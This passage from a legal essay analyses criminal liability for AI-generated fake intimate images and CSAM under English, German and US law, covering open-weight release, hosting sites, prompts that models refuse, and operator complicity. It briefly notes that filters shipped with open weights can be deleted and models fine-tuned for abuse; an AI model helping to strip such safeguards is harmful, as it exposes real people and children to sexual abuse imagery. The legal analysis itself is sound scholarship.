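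A laboratory that expects ten million downloads may well have the state of mind that section 45 requires. Making a fake intimate image of an adult without consent is a crime in England, and the laboratory's staff can read the research on what people do with open models. It is enough for them to believe that someone will do an act that amounts to the offence, even if they do not know who will commit it or who the victim will be.

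This literal reading has an odd consequence. In the earlier invented example, one download in 5,000 led to a fake intimate image. If the downloads are independent, the chance of at least one such image depends on the number of downloads as follows:

| Downloads | Expected number of cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 86% |
| 100,000 | 20 | Practically 100% |
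| 10,000,000 | 2,000 | Practically 100% |

A laboratory that expects a hundred thousand people to download a model believes, or should believe, that someone will commit a crime with it, while a student who expects a hundred downloads of the same model does not. If that belief were enough for a guilty state of mind, the laboratory would have one, and so would makers of kitchen knives. The student would not, even though each copy of the model is equally dangerous and the student may have taken less care than the laboratory.

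A court could avoid this result by requiring a belief about particular recipients, or at least about a particular group of them. *R v Sadique* (2013) involved that kind of belief. The Court of Appeal upheld the section 46 conviction of a man whose business supplied cutting agents, chemicals with lawful uses that dealers also mix with illegal drugs. The prosecution's case was that he was supplying drug dealers. A laboratory that releases a model to everyone has a belief about downloaders as a whole, and no reason to suspect any one of them.

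This narrower reading is fairer, but it adds words that Parliament did not write. A judge might prefer to accept that the laboratory has the necessary belief and let it rely on section 50, which gives a defence to anyone who proves that they acted reasonably in the circumstances they knew of, or reasonably believed to exist. The jury must consider the seriousness of the expected crime, the purpose for which the accused claims to have acted and any authority they claim to have had, and it can also consider other matters, such as safeguards. The Law Commission, the official body whose proposals led to these offences, illustrated the defence with a motorist who changes lanes to let a speeding driver pass.

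A laboratory that tested its model, removed what it could and released the weights for research and ordinary creative work would have a good defence. Skipping the tests to beat a competitor would leave it with a poor defence, particularly if the expected crimes included making CSAM. But the accused bears the burden of proof, and "reasonable" gives a developer very little guidance before release. A jury would have to decide what counts as reasonable, which a regulator could have specified in advance. Moving abroad would not avoid the problem, since the offences can apply to someone in another country who believes that the crime might take place in England or Wales.

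### Does a model contain what it learned from?

Anyone who stores model weights on a laptop controls a file and can possess it like any other. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* removes any doubt for CSAM generators, because section 46A covers electronic information. Most celebrity variants on Civitai were small add-on files that work only with a separate base model. A file of this kind can still count as a CSAM generator, because the offence covers things that merely facilitate making CSAM.

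In the Getty case, the judge found that downloading Stability's model brought a copy into the country, but that people who used the company's hosted service never received one. By the same reasoning, a visitor to an abusive website does not possess the weights of the model it runs. Section 46A also covers services, but it is hard to see how anyone except the operator could possess a service.

It is harder to decide whether someone who has a model's weights also has the images used to train it. Two copyright rulings in November 2025 gave different answers. In London, the picture agency Getty Images argued that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of its photographs because Stability had copied them during training. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed that an infringing copy could be purely electronic. But she held that something that has never contained a copy cannot be an infringing copy,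 and that the weights were "purely the product of the patterns and features" the model had learned. She distinguished an earlier case in which a memory chip was an infringing copy only while it held the copied work.

A week later, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a suit by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, the court held that a language model that had memorised song lyrics contained a reproduction of them, and that giving them to a user in response to a prompt was a further reproduction. The lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters, but this was no defence. It was enough that the model could produce recognisable lyrics, as the law firm CMS explains.

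The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Getty and Stability agreed that the weights did not store the photographs, so the English judge never had to decide how the law treats a model that has memorised one. In the Munich case, the model reproduced the lyrics. Both courts could accept that a model contains a work if someone can retrieve that work from it, though the English judge did not hold this.

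Neither ruling was final. The English judge gave Getty permission to appeal, describing the question as one "on which the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing, which was due in November 2026. OpenAI announced an appeal against the Munich ruling, according to Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI strengthening copyright in the age of AI*. Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that the Munich ruling stretches the meaning of reproduction and undermines the EU's exception for text and data mining.

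The Munich reasoning would help a prosecutor argue that a trained model is itself an unlawful image, at least if testers could make it return a particular abuse photograph from its training data. But that argument should apply only to memorised images. A capable image model can also produce countless new pictures, including unlawful ones. If being able to produce a picture meant containing it, everyone with such a model would already possess all of them.

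Copyright cases also offer little guidance on fault, because a copyright owner can win an order against someone who copied innocently, whereas a person accused of possessing an indecent image can rely on not having known about it. Possession also requires control. In *R v Porter* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that a person who can no longer retrieve deleted images does not possess them. Most people who download a model do not know which images it has memorised or how to extract them, so their case is at least as strong as that of someone who knows what he deleted. A laboratory whose own testers have extracted an unlawful image would find it much harder to argue that it lacked knowledge or control.

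### Websites that host weights

A site that stores other people's models could easily store an unlawful one without knowing. Sections 46B and 66K, also added by the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, therefore exempt it from the offences on CSAM generators and intimate-image generators. The exemption applies if the site did not know what the file was when a user uploaded it and the user was not acting under the site's authority or control. Once the site knows, it keeps the exemption only if it promptly removes the file or disables access to it.

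If a site loses its exemption, the prosecutor must still prove the offence. This is simple for a CSAM generator, because a site that knowingly keeps the file possesses it. Possessing a generator of fake intimate images is not an offence, so the prosecutor must show that the site supplies the file or offers to, and that a reasonable person would think the site supplies or offers it for making such images. A page with a sexual description and a download button would be strong evidence.

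The exemptions depend on what the site actually knows, whereas an ordinary person charged with possessing a CSAM generator has to prove that they had no cause to suspect what it was. A site with many reasons for suspicion but no actual knowledge is therefore better protected than a private individual in the same position. That gives a cautious lawyer some reason to advise the site not to investigate. Courts often treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which reduces the problem, but a prosecutor would have to prove that somebody at the site chose not to find out.

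It is not especially difficult for hosts to check for harmful models, since Hawkins and colleagues needed only names and descriptions to identify them. Civitai said publicly that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM, and the researchers found no model there designed for photorealistic pictures of minors. But the site also hosted tens of thousands of models of real adults. Its policy at the time banned sexual pictures of real people but did not clearly ban models that could make them, so an uploader could comply by advertising the model with a non-sexual picture. Hugging Face had stricter written rules but still hosted almost 200 models of real people.

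Both exemptions have limits that matter to a commercial host. They cover storing what users provide, but a site that runs a model for its visitors is providing a service of its own. They also apply only to the new offences, so a site that knows what one of its models is for and leaves it online could, at least in principle, still be charged with assisting crime under the 2007 Act.

### Gun blueprints and free speech

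Legislatures have already had to deal with files that let people make a dangerous object at home. In 2013 the American company Defense Distributed published plans for a plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. People downloaded the plans about 100,000 times in two days before the State Department demanded their removal. Copies kept circulating, as copies of a model's weights would after their release.

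In 2015, New South Wales banned possession of digital blueprints for making guns on 3D printers or electronic milling machines, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. A person who controls a blueprint possesses it, even if it is stored on someone else's computer. Licensed gunmakers are exempt. Others have a defence if they did not know about the file and could not reasonably have known, if they got rid of an unsolicited copy, or if they acted for the public benefit. In 2018, New Jersey instead banned distributing such files to people in the state who are not licensed or registered manufacturers.

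These laws would work fairly well for the adapter's tuned model, whose use is as obvious as a blueprint's, and the New South Wales defences would help a researcher who studied it. If the offence covered a general-purpose model, it would have the same fault as any simple possession offence, because nearly everyone who had the model would need a defence.

American legislatures also have to respect the First Amendment, which protects the publication of much computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, ruling that the government could regulate what the program did when someone ran it.

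Courts have not settled how these cases apply to weights, which are long lists of numbers that people cannot read as they read source code. A judge could decide that publishing weights expresses nothing. A researcher could reply that scientists learn from them and publish them for that reason. Even if weights count as speech, *Corley* suggests that the government could restrict them because of what they do, as long as the restriction was not much broader than necessary. A law against models built for abuse would be more likely to survive a court challenge than a ban on releasing any model that someone might misuse.

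Dangerous information has separate legal protection. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state cannot punish someone for advocating crime unless they intend to provoke imminent lawbreaking and are likely to succeed. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), an appeals court treated deliberate help differently and let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help murderers.

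A federal statute on bomb-making instructions takes a similar approach. Someone who publishes the instructions to the world commits an offence only if they intend people to use them in a violent federal crime. Knowledge is enough if they teach a particular person who they know plans to use the instructions that way. Applied to AI models, this rule would cover an adapter who wants to help abusers, but not a laboratory that is merely certain some strangers will misuse its work. It would settle the question that sections 45 and 46 of the British Act leave open in the laboratory's favour.

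### Open release or a duty before it

One argument against holding developers liable for releasing model weights is that open models benefit lawful users, for example by protecting privacy and allowing independent research. Legal risk would also affect developers unequally. A wealthy company can hire lawyers or offer its model only through a website, while a university group may decide not to publish. If only a few companies can afford to release models, everyone else depends on their prices and rules. Liability would add little safety if abusers switched to another model, and the public would still lose the benefits of open release.

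These are good reasons not to make release itself a crime, but weaker reasons for letting a developer release a model unchecked, because the developer's last good opportunity to prevent misuse is before release. The IWF has asked companies to evaluate and safeguard models before releasing them, according to *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*, a notice from the children's safeguarding board ESCB. In the first half of 2026, children made 420 reports of suspected faked sexual images of themselves to a British helpline, more than in all of 2025.

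A duty to test would have to cover what the model can produce, because a developer cannot rely on having cleaned the data. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that, in preliminary work, her team filtered out about 94% of a model's training data for a concept, such as images of children. The model could still combine that concept with another, for instance by showing a child wearing glasses.

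A law that requires developers to test whether their models can produce CSAM also needs to make that testing legal. In the United States, a tester may commit a federal crime if the model produces such images, and a state exemption, such as the one in Arkansas, does not protect against federal charges. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, recommends that Congress protect good-faith testers. She would limit the protection to people whom a company employs or has under contract, because offenders might pretend to be testers. Until Congress acts, a law requiring American developers to run these tests could leave them unable to comply without committing a federal crime.

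The European Union's new ban on AI systems that can produce this material already imposes something like a duty at release. According to the official explanation, safeguards must take account of foreseeable attempts to bypass them without significant technical modification. A filter that comes with the weights therefore counts for almost nothing if a user can delete it in a minute. Refusal training and data cleaning count for more because they change the model itself.

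No developer can guarantee that a model will stay safe after somebody retrains it, and Hawkins and colleagues accept that open developers cannot completely prevent deepfakes. A fair duty would therefore require reasonable precautions and honest testing, without making the developer liable for every later version. It should also exempt models too weak to produce convincing images, so that students and hobbyists do not have to file reports on them.

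In Case 1, suppose the laboratory's own tests show that its model readily produces nude pictures of real people from a simple request. If the laboratory releases the weights anyway, it has breached the duty, whether or not an adapter later modifies them. It would also struggle to prove under section 50 that it acted reasonably. Now suppose the tests show that the model does this badly and rarely, and the adapter's tuning supplies most of the missing ability. The laboratory has then met any duty the law could fairly impose. It may still believe that someone will misuse the model, but the model's lawful value and the precautions give it a good defence.

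The arguments for open release do not help the adapter, and no safety test could make the tuned version acceptable. Even if the adapter were not convicted under section 66I, perhaps after a dispute about what a reasonable person would think, a prosecutor could use section 45. Someone who labels a model as a tool for making sexual images of real people, and sees the number of downloads grow, would struggle to deny believing that some of those people have not consented.

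The website's exemption from liability depends on when it learned what it was hosting. If the colleague finds the model's page and sends the site a complaint with a link, the site can no longer claim ignorance once a staff member has read the complaint and looked at the page. It must then remove the model promptly. If it does, it keeps its exemption, even though the user who made her picture still has his copy of the model.

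## Prompting: liability for the request

In Case 1, the user is the first person in the generation chain who wants a fake picture of the colleague in particular, and the prompt is usually the first act that shows it.

The prompt is an attractive point for the criminal law to intervene because nobody else has to make a free choice between the request and the picture, so it is easy to blame the user for the result. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues likewise regard the user as the main offender in most cases under German law. The prompt may also record the user's aim in his own words, before any picture exists. But a prompt takes seconds to write and may produce nothing.

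### Creating and requesting a fake intimate image

In England and Wales, creating a purported intimate image of an adult and requesting one are separate offences. Section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added them to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 as sections 66E and 66F.

Under section 66E, it is an offence to intentionally create such an image of someone who does not consent, unless the creator reasonably believes that they do. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the creator wanted to humiliate anyone or planned to share the image. Editing a real intimate photograph, for example by brightening it, is not an offence under this section if the result shows no more of the person's body.

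Section 66F applies the same rules on intention and consent to requests. The offence is complete even if nobody makes the image, and the person asked can be anywhere in the world. Asking for a particular detail and accepting somebody's offer to make an image are also offences. According to UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes on Commons Amendments* (2025), if several people vote in an online poll for the same fake image, each of them commits the offence.

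The relevant consent under section 66F is consent to the request. A woman who lets her partner ask one artist for a nude picture of her has not agreed to him posting the same request on a public forum.

Only magistrates' courts try these offences, and the maximum sentence is currently six months in prison, an unlimited fine or both. The government first proposed only a fine for creating an image, arguing that prosecutors could add other charges, such as threatening to share it. Baroness Owen, the Conservative peer who led the campaign for the requesting offence, replied that survivors found a fine insulting, as Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025) records. She also opposed a defence of reasonable excuse, but the final Act includes one for both offences. The accused must prove the excuse, and the government expects that they will very rarely succeed.

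*The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought both offences into force on 6 February 2026, too late to cover the thousands of images of "digitally undressed" women and children that Grok users had made around the turn of the year.

### Does a machine receive a request?

In *What does the law have to say about Grok, digital undressing* (2026), the law firm Mills & Reeve thought that a court might have to decide whether Grok's users or the company behind it "created" those images, but that section 66F would cover the users either way. The wording of section 66F makes it less certain that users are covered.

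Under section 66F, a request is either directed to "a particular person or persons" or made available to people without being directed to anybody in particular. The section does not mention machines. The official notes give only examples of requests to other people, such as forum posts and replies to offers. The parliamentary debate was also about people. Lord Pannick, who supported Owen's amendment, told the Lords that those who make the images are often outside the country, so the law needed to reach the people in Britain who ask for them.

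Parliament expressly provided in section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006 that a person can make a false representation by submitting it to a system or device, with or without human involvement. A defence lawyer could point out that section 66F has no such provision.

The prosecutor would have a reasonable answer if the model is a hosted service. In English statutes, "person" normally includes a company, so a prompt to a chatbot might be a request to the company that operates it. A prompt in a public post on X, where Grok answers users, is also available to people generally. But neither argument works against someone who runs a model on his own computer, because no other person receives his prompt. The better reading is that section 66F does not apply to him. Whether it applies to private prompts on a hosted service will remain doubtful until a court decides.

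This doubt matters mainly when the model refuses, because if the model produces the picture, the prosecutor can charge the user with creating it.

### Refused and impossible requests

Without a special offence, a prosecutor would have to rely on attempt, which in English law requires an act that goes beyond mere preparation. Submitting a prompt normally meets that test, because the user has nothing left to do. In *R v Jones* (1990), a man got into a rival's car and pointed a loaded shotgun at him. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for attempted murder, even though he still had to release the safety catch and pull the trigger.

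A prompt that someone has typed but not sent is a harder case. In *Card, Cross & Jones Criminal Law*, Card and Molloy (2018) regard *Johnston v R* as persuasive authority that a jury can consider the accused's intention when deciding whether an act was more than preparation. English courts may follow that decision but don't have to. If they do, the user's earlier messages might count against him. But he could still delete the prompt, so a court should be slow to convict him.

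A model's refusal does not prevent a conviction for attempt. Under the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*, a person can attempt a crime that is impossible on the facts, and the court judges his intention by the facts as he believed them to be. In *R v Shivpuri* (1986), the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a man who handled harmless plant material that he thought was illegal drugs. As Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Interactive key cases* summarises the ruling, a jury should ask whether the accused intended the offence and did something more than merely preparatory to it.

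By this reasoning, a user who asks a text-only chatbot for an unlawful picture, believing that it can draw, may be guilty of an attempt, but one who knows that it can't draw is not trying to make a picture. A user who asks for a lawful picture in the mistaken belief that it is illegal attempts no crime, because the offence they have in mind does not exist.

However, the 1981 Act generally covers only offences that the Crown Court can try. These include making CSAM, and Crown Prosecution Service guidance confirms that the law applies to realistic AI-generated images however they are made. Only magistrates can try the offence of creating a fake intimate image of an adult, so attempting to create one is not an offence.

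| What the user wants | The model complies | The model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic CSAM | Making an indecent image | Attempt |
| A fake intimate image of an adult without consent | Creating the image (section 66E) | No attempt; an offence only if the prompt counts as a request under section 66F |
| Information for a terrorist attack the user intends to commit | Preparing for terrorism | Preparing for terrorism |

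Holder (2026), in *Non-Consensual Intimate Images & Purported Intimate Images Criminalised*, quotes the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, as saying that people commit an offence if they create "or attempt to create" such content. If an AI model refuses the prompt, this is correct only if section 66F covers requests made to machines.

Parliament could remove the doubt by extending the law of attempt to section 66E, as it has already done for low-value shoplifting, another offence that only magistrates can try. This would be better than reading section 66F broadly, because attempt requires an intention to create the image, whereas someone could intentionally request an image while hoping for a refusal.

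A prosecutor could not fill the gap by charging the user with conspiring with the model, because conspiracy requires an agreement with another person and a model is not a person. Nor can a user incite a model to commit a crime, since a model cannot commit crimes. If the user mistook a chatbot for a human accomplice, a charge of attempted conspiracy would also fail, because the 1981 Act excludes it. But two friends who agree to make a fake nude picture of a classmate can be guilty of conspiracy, even though neither would be guilty of an attempt if he tried alone and failed.

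### OpenAI's proposal on attempts

Under the Model Penal Code, which not every American state follows, a person attempts a crime if they act with the purpose of causing a criminal result and need to do nothing more to cause it. Submitting a prompt fits this description well.

In its child protection blueprint, *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), OpenAI recommends that state laws clearly prohibit attempts to produce or solicit CSAM, including deliberate prompts that a safeguard blocks. It cites research showing that 45 states had laws on AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM by August 2025, but a law against the finished image does not necessarily cover attempts that produce no image.

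The company has an obvious interest in directing prosecutors towards users, but its argument is a good one. If only finished images count, a user escapes liability when a careful operator blocks his request, while someone with the same aim is convicted because he chose a service with a poor filter. The first user can then keep trying other services until one complies.

The proposal covers only intentional attempts. OpenAI also recommends legal protection for good-faith safety testing, so that researchers do not become suspects. A statute would need to state both limits, because a tester and an offender may use identical prompts.

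### Four users

Suppose four people use the same image service. One asks for a nude picture of a neighbour because he wants to have it. He has the intention that section 66E requires. If the service produces the picture, he is guilty unless he reasonably believed that she consented or can prove a reasonable excuse.

Another user types the same request out of curiosity about what the service will do. Curiosity is his motive, but he may still intend to create the picture. He does if he wants to see it appear, even if he plans to delete it a moment later, but not if he is sure that the service will refuse and only wants to read the refusal. A jury may find it hard to tell which was the case, and it would probably be less willing to believe that he only expected a refusal if he tried again with different wording.

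Section 66E covers only images, so it does not apply to a novelist who asks for a written scene about a fake nude picture. It also does not apply to a picture of an invented adult. The novelist would need a reasonable excuse only for a realistic intimate image of a real person, and calling it an illustration would probably not be enough. A fictional purpose gives even less protection if the picture is realistic CSAM, because the law does not require the child to exist.

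The last user asks for a picture of his sister on a beach, and the service returns a nude one. He did not intentionally create or request an intimate image, so he has committed neither offence. If the unexpected result were CSAM, he would also not be guilty of making an indecent image of a child, because he did not make it knowingly. But if he repeats the prompt after seeing what it produces, he is not making the next picture by accident.

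### What prompt logs can prove

These distinctions depend on the user's state of mind, and the operator's log is often the best evidence of it. The log can record the exact words of the prompt, the time, the account and what the service returned. A series of reworded requests after several refusals is much stronger evidence of intent than a single prompt.

A log does not prove who typed a prompt, since people share devices and lose control of accounts. It can also mislead if the police receive only part of it. For example, a violent sentence from a detective story may look like a plan to an investigator who hasn't seen the rest of the story. OpenAI's blueprint therefore recommends that companies report repeated attempts in sequence, and that reports about suspected grooming or trafficking include enough of the conversation to make its meaning clear.

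It also recommends that a person review what automated systems flag before the company reports it. An invented example shows why. Suppose that 100 out of ten million prompts are deliberate attempts to make CSAM, and that a detector finds 95 of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. It would flag about 10,095 prompts, and fewer than 1% of those would be real attempts. If the company sent them all to the police, nearly all the reports officers investigated would be about innocent people.

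Investigators may also find logs late, perhaps when police seize a phone for another reason. For offences under sections 66E and 66F, prosecutors have up to three years from the offence to bring a charge, provided they do so within six months of having enough evidence. If the model ran on the user's own computer, police would have to find the evidence there. Punishing prompts is therefore likely to affect users of hosted services most, although an operator can also refuse, warn or ban those users.

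### Punishing a prompt and punishing a thought

Punishing a user for a request the model refused can seem close to punishing a thought. No picture is produced, and the victim may never learn of the request. People also tell chatbots things they would not tell anybody else, and many treat a prompt more like a diary entry than a step towards a crime.

A prompt differs from a diary entry because the user expects it to produce something. Larry Alexander and Ferzan oppose punishing people who can still decide not to cause the harm. They would have less reason to object to punishing someone who has submitted a prompt, at least if the harm is the picture's existence. If the harm is its publication, the user still controls whether that happens, so their objection would still apply. Duff's account of attacks also supports liability, because it holds that someone who tries to wrong a particular person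 has attacked her even if he was bound to fail.

The objection is stronger as a point about evidence. Someone who buys specialised tools for a crime has spent time and money, and has had several chances to reconsider. A prompt can be typed on impulse in a few seconds, so one refused request is much weaker evidence of determination. Asking another person is also more dangerous than asking a machine that refuses, because that person may agree, or may pass on the victim's name and photograph.

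These are good reasons to reserve prosecution for cases of serious intended harm with clear proof of purpose. Trying to make CSAM is serious intended harm, and persisting after refusals will often be clear proof of purpose. For a single blocked request for a fake nude of an adult, a warning or a ban from the service is usually more proportionate than a criminal record.

### The users in Cases 1 and 2

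The user in Case 1 commits the section 66E offence when his computer produces a convincing picture of his colleague. He faces up to six months in prison, while the adapter who supplied the model faces up to three years under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The difference is defensible to the extent that one adapter can equip thousands of users, but it may seem strange to the colleague.

If the model produces only a blur that nobody could mistake for a photograph, he has probably committed no offence by prompting it. He has not created a purported intimate image, he cannot be guilty of attempting to create one, and no other person received his request. If he had instead asked the adapter to make the picture for him, he would have been guilty under section 66F as soon as he sent the message.

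In Case 2 the attack is unlawful, but the chatbot's answers may be entirely lawful. If the planned attack is terrorism, asking the chatbot for help can itself be the offence of preparing for it, whether or not the chatbot answers. If the user plans to kill people out of a private grudge, his questions are probably only preparation, which is not enough for attempted murder.

The prompts in Case 2 will therefore often matter more as evidence than as crimes. They can help prove after an attack that the killer planned it, but beforehand they may be too ambiguous to justify an arrest. OpenAI's reviewers did not think the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account justified even a report to the police.

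## Generation: whose act the output is

Once a user submits a prompt, a computer produces the output without any further human decision. A computer cannot commit a crime, so a court can punish someone only by treating the output as a person's act. The offender might be the user, with the model as a tool, or the operator, because its system produced the output. The operator might also be an accomplice to the user's offence.

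### A tool, a maker or an accomplice

Treating the model as a tool works well in Case 1, where the user wants a fake picture of his colleague, asks for it and gets it. Criminal law has long held people responsible for what they do through someone who cannot make a responsible choice. In *R v Michael* (1840), a woman who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse poison and said it was medicine. The nurse put it aside, and the nurse's small son gave it to the baby. The judges upheld the mother's murder conviction because the boy had no idea what he was doing. A model is even less able than a small child to take responsibility for the result.

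This answer fails when the user neither wanted nor expected the unlawful part of the output. A man who asks for a picture of his sister on a beach and gets a nude image of her has committed no offence, yet the image may harm her as much as one he had requested.

Treating the operator as the maker would cover that case, and one court has done something similar in copyright law. The Munich Regional Court held OpenAI responsible for song lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, rather than the users who had asked for them. The prompts were simple, and OpenAI had chosen the training data and built the model.

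Criminal law is harder to apply in this way because it usually requires knowledge, as the English offence of making an indecent image of a child does. A print-shop employee who looks at such a picture and prints it commits the offence. A shop with a self-service copier normally does not, because no employee has seen the picture. A hosted model is like the copier in that respect, but it composes the picture and can refuse a job. Those differences are good reasons to require operators to take precautions, but they do not prove that anyone at the company knew about a particular image.

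Treating the operator as an accomplice avoids the problem of calling it the maker, but an accomplice is liable only if someone else committed a crime. The man who wanted a beach picture didn't commit one, so the operator can't be his accomplice. A legislature that wants to cover accidental output has to give the operator a duty of its own.

### Why a later choice breaks the chain

A prosecutor might try to avoid these difficulties by arguing that the developer or operator caused the harm, since without the model there would have been no picture, and without the chatbot's answers there might have been no attack. But courts do not treat every necessary condition as a legal cause. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that courts normally do not trace a result back past a free, deliberate and informed human act.

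The House of Lords applied this principle in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. Supplying the drug was a crime, but Kennedy was not guilty of manslaughter, because the other man was an adult who knew what the drug was and chose to inject it.

The later choice must be free and informed. In *R v Pagett* (1983), a man used a pregnant teenager as a shield while he fired at police officers, who shot back and killed her. The Court of Appeal held that he had caused her death, because the officers were defending themselves and doing their duty.

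In Case 1, the adapter, the user and the person who posts the picture all choose freely, so an English court would be unlikely to hold that the laboratory caused the picture. The model's response does not break the chain of causation between the user's prompt and the picture, because it is not a person's choice. In Case 2, the attacker decides to shoot after the chatbot answers, and that decision almost certainly prevents a court from holding that the company caused the deaths.

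Pollution law shows that a legislature can choose a different rule. In the *Empress Car* case (1998), a company kept a diesel tank near a river, with an outlet that anyone could open. Somebody opened it, and the House of Lords held that the company had caused the pollution. The Lords reasoned that a stranger's interference with a tank is an ordinary event, and that Parliament had imposed strict liability to make companies guard against such events. In *Kennedy* the judges refused to extend this reasoning to manslaughter. The reasoning suits a regulatory duty on AI operators much better than a homicide charge, because misuse of an image editor is also an ordinary event that a company can prepare for.

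### Complicity and how much someone helped

The law of complicity can make a helper liable where the rule on causation does not. English law requires a crime, an act that assisted or encouraged it, and an intention to assist or encourage it. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the helper caused the crime, or even that the criminal would have failed without the help. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the Supreme Court held that foreseeing another person's crime is evidence of an intention to assist or encourage it, but not a substitute for that intention.

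A helper can be liable without knowing every detail of the crime. In *R v Bainbridge* (1960), a man bought cutting equipment that burglars later used to break into a bank. The Court of Criminal Appeal held that he had to know what type of crime they intended, but not which bank or day. Suspecting that they intended something illegal was not enough. The adapter in Case 1 knows the type of crime, even if he has never heard of the colleague.

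Doing nothing can also amount to assistance if a person has the right to control what someone else does. In *Tuck v Robson* (1970), a publican let customers go on drinking after hours, and the court held that he had aided their offence. An operator has similar control over its own service. If a manager knows that a customer is using it to make fake intimate images and lets him continue, a prosecutor could compare the manager to the publican. The comparison does not work for the attack in Case 2, because the company could have closed the attacker's account but had no control over his gun.

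The philosopher Alex Kaiserman objects to accomplice liability because it ignores how much each person contributed. A lookout who stands on a corner for five minutes can be guilty of the same murder as the man who planned and committed it. In *Against Accomplice Liability* (2021), Kaiserman proposes to replace accomplice liability with offences graded by each person's contribution to the harm, whether or not somebody else's choice came between that contribution and the harm.

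Under his proposal, the adapter in Case 1 would be guilty of a fairly serious offence, and a website that knowingly hosted the tuned model would be guilty of a lesser one. This seems more accurate than saying that both made the picture. Defenders of the present law can reply that judges already consider each person's degree of involvement when sentencing. That reply is weakest for murder, because English judges must give accomplices a life sentence too.

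His proposal needs a way to measure contributions, which would be difficult when the contribution is information. Suppose a chatbot gave an attacker an answer he could have found in a library within ten minutes. The chatbot made little difference, but that does not settle how much it contributed. If two people push a car that either could have moved alone, both contribute even though neither is necessary. A jury would have little to guide it in deciding how much a few factual answers contributed to a massacre.

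### The German study

The most detailed analysis of complicity for AI developers and operators concerns CSAM under German law. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues started with a scenario in which a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose image model and deliberately uses it to make realistic CSAM. The developer used state-of-the-art safeguards in training but has no contact with the model after release and doesn't mention CSAM in its terms of use. The researchers then varied twelve properties of the model or service to see how each affected the provider's liability.

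Two Bavarian prosecutors who specialise in cybercrime and two legal scholars judged the scenarios separately. Two computer scientists compared the answers, and the whole group then discussed the differences until the lawyers agreed. Separate judging is a sensible way to stop one confident expert from leading the others. But the published results give only the agreed view. The lawyers' first answers differed, and publishing those disagreements would have shown developers where the law is least certain.

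In the baseline scenario, the user is the main offender, and the provider may be guilty of aiding. German law punishes these CSAM offences only if they are intentional, which excludes negligence but includes conditional intent.

| Property varied | Effect on the provider's liability |
|---|---|
| Modified model | If the original developer modified it, the same person remains responsible; if a third party did, liability falls mainly on the last modifier |
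| General or specific purpose | None by itself |
| Nudity as a stated purpose | Helps to prove intent; a stated purpose of making CSAM makes intent clear |
| Artistic instead of realistic images | A user who keeps them private commits no offence, but the provider remains at risk because it cannot know what users plan |
| Hosted service or app | The provider may learn of misuse and then have to act; if another company runs the model, a court must examine what each contributed |
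| Location and nationality | Hosting abroad gives no safe protection, since German law can cover CSAM offences committed by foreigners abroad |
| Terms of use that forbid CSAM | No protection, and possible evidence of foresight |
| Outdated or missing safeguards | May show that the provider accepted the risk |
| Model reachable online | More control, and so more opportunity to notice and stop misuse |
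| Stored prompts and images | No liability without actual knowledge; after that, the provider must remove or block the material without delay |
| Sharing features | A provider that knowingly allows sharing may be aiding distribution |
| Selling users' histories | A provider that knows they contain CSAM may itself be guilty of distributing it |

Safeguards are the most important of these properties. The lawyers think a charge of aiding is unlikely if the safeguards reduce the risk to a level that criminal law tolerates. They judge an open model's safeguards on the day of the download, which is a problem for academics who place models in permanent archives. A model that met the best standard in 2024 may fall short of the newer standard when somebody downloads it in 2027, and the archive may not let the researcher update or withdraw it.

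The shift of liability to the last modifier makes a case against the original developer harder to prove, but the study warns researchers that they may still be liable if someone modifies and misuses their model.

The argument about terms of use goes too far in one respect. A ban on making CSAM is good evidence that the provider foresaw the risk, but conditional intent also requires that the provider accepted it, and people often forbid things because they do not accept them. A prosecutor would need other evidence of acceptance, such as a company that wrote the ban and then built no filter. The study also treats technical expertise as a reason to doubt that a provider really trusted its users. But expertise alone does not show acceptance either, because an expert is both more likely to foresee misuse and better able to prevent it.

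German courts also treat everyday business help leniently. A supplier who merely thinks a customer might commit a crime is normally not an accomplice, unless the customer was recognisably inclined to commit one. A provider with millions of unknown users could rely on this rule, at least until it learned what a particular user was doing.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues recall a case from the early internet. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year prison sentence because customers were using the service to reach CSAM. A higher court overturned the conviction the next year. When Mojica-Hanke and colleagues published their study in January 2026, they knew of no pending criminal case against an AI provider. By May, authorities in Florida and Paris had opened criminal investigations.

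### American limits on liability for lawful products

Three recent U.S. Supreme Court decisions make it difficult to hold a supplier liable for what some customers do with a lawful product. All three were civil cases, but in the first two the Court drew on the criminal law of aiding and abetting.

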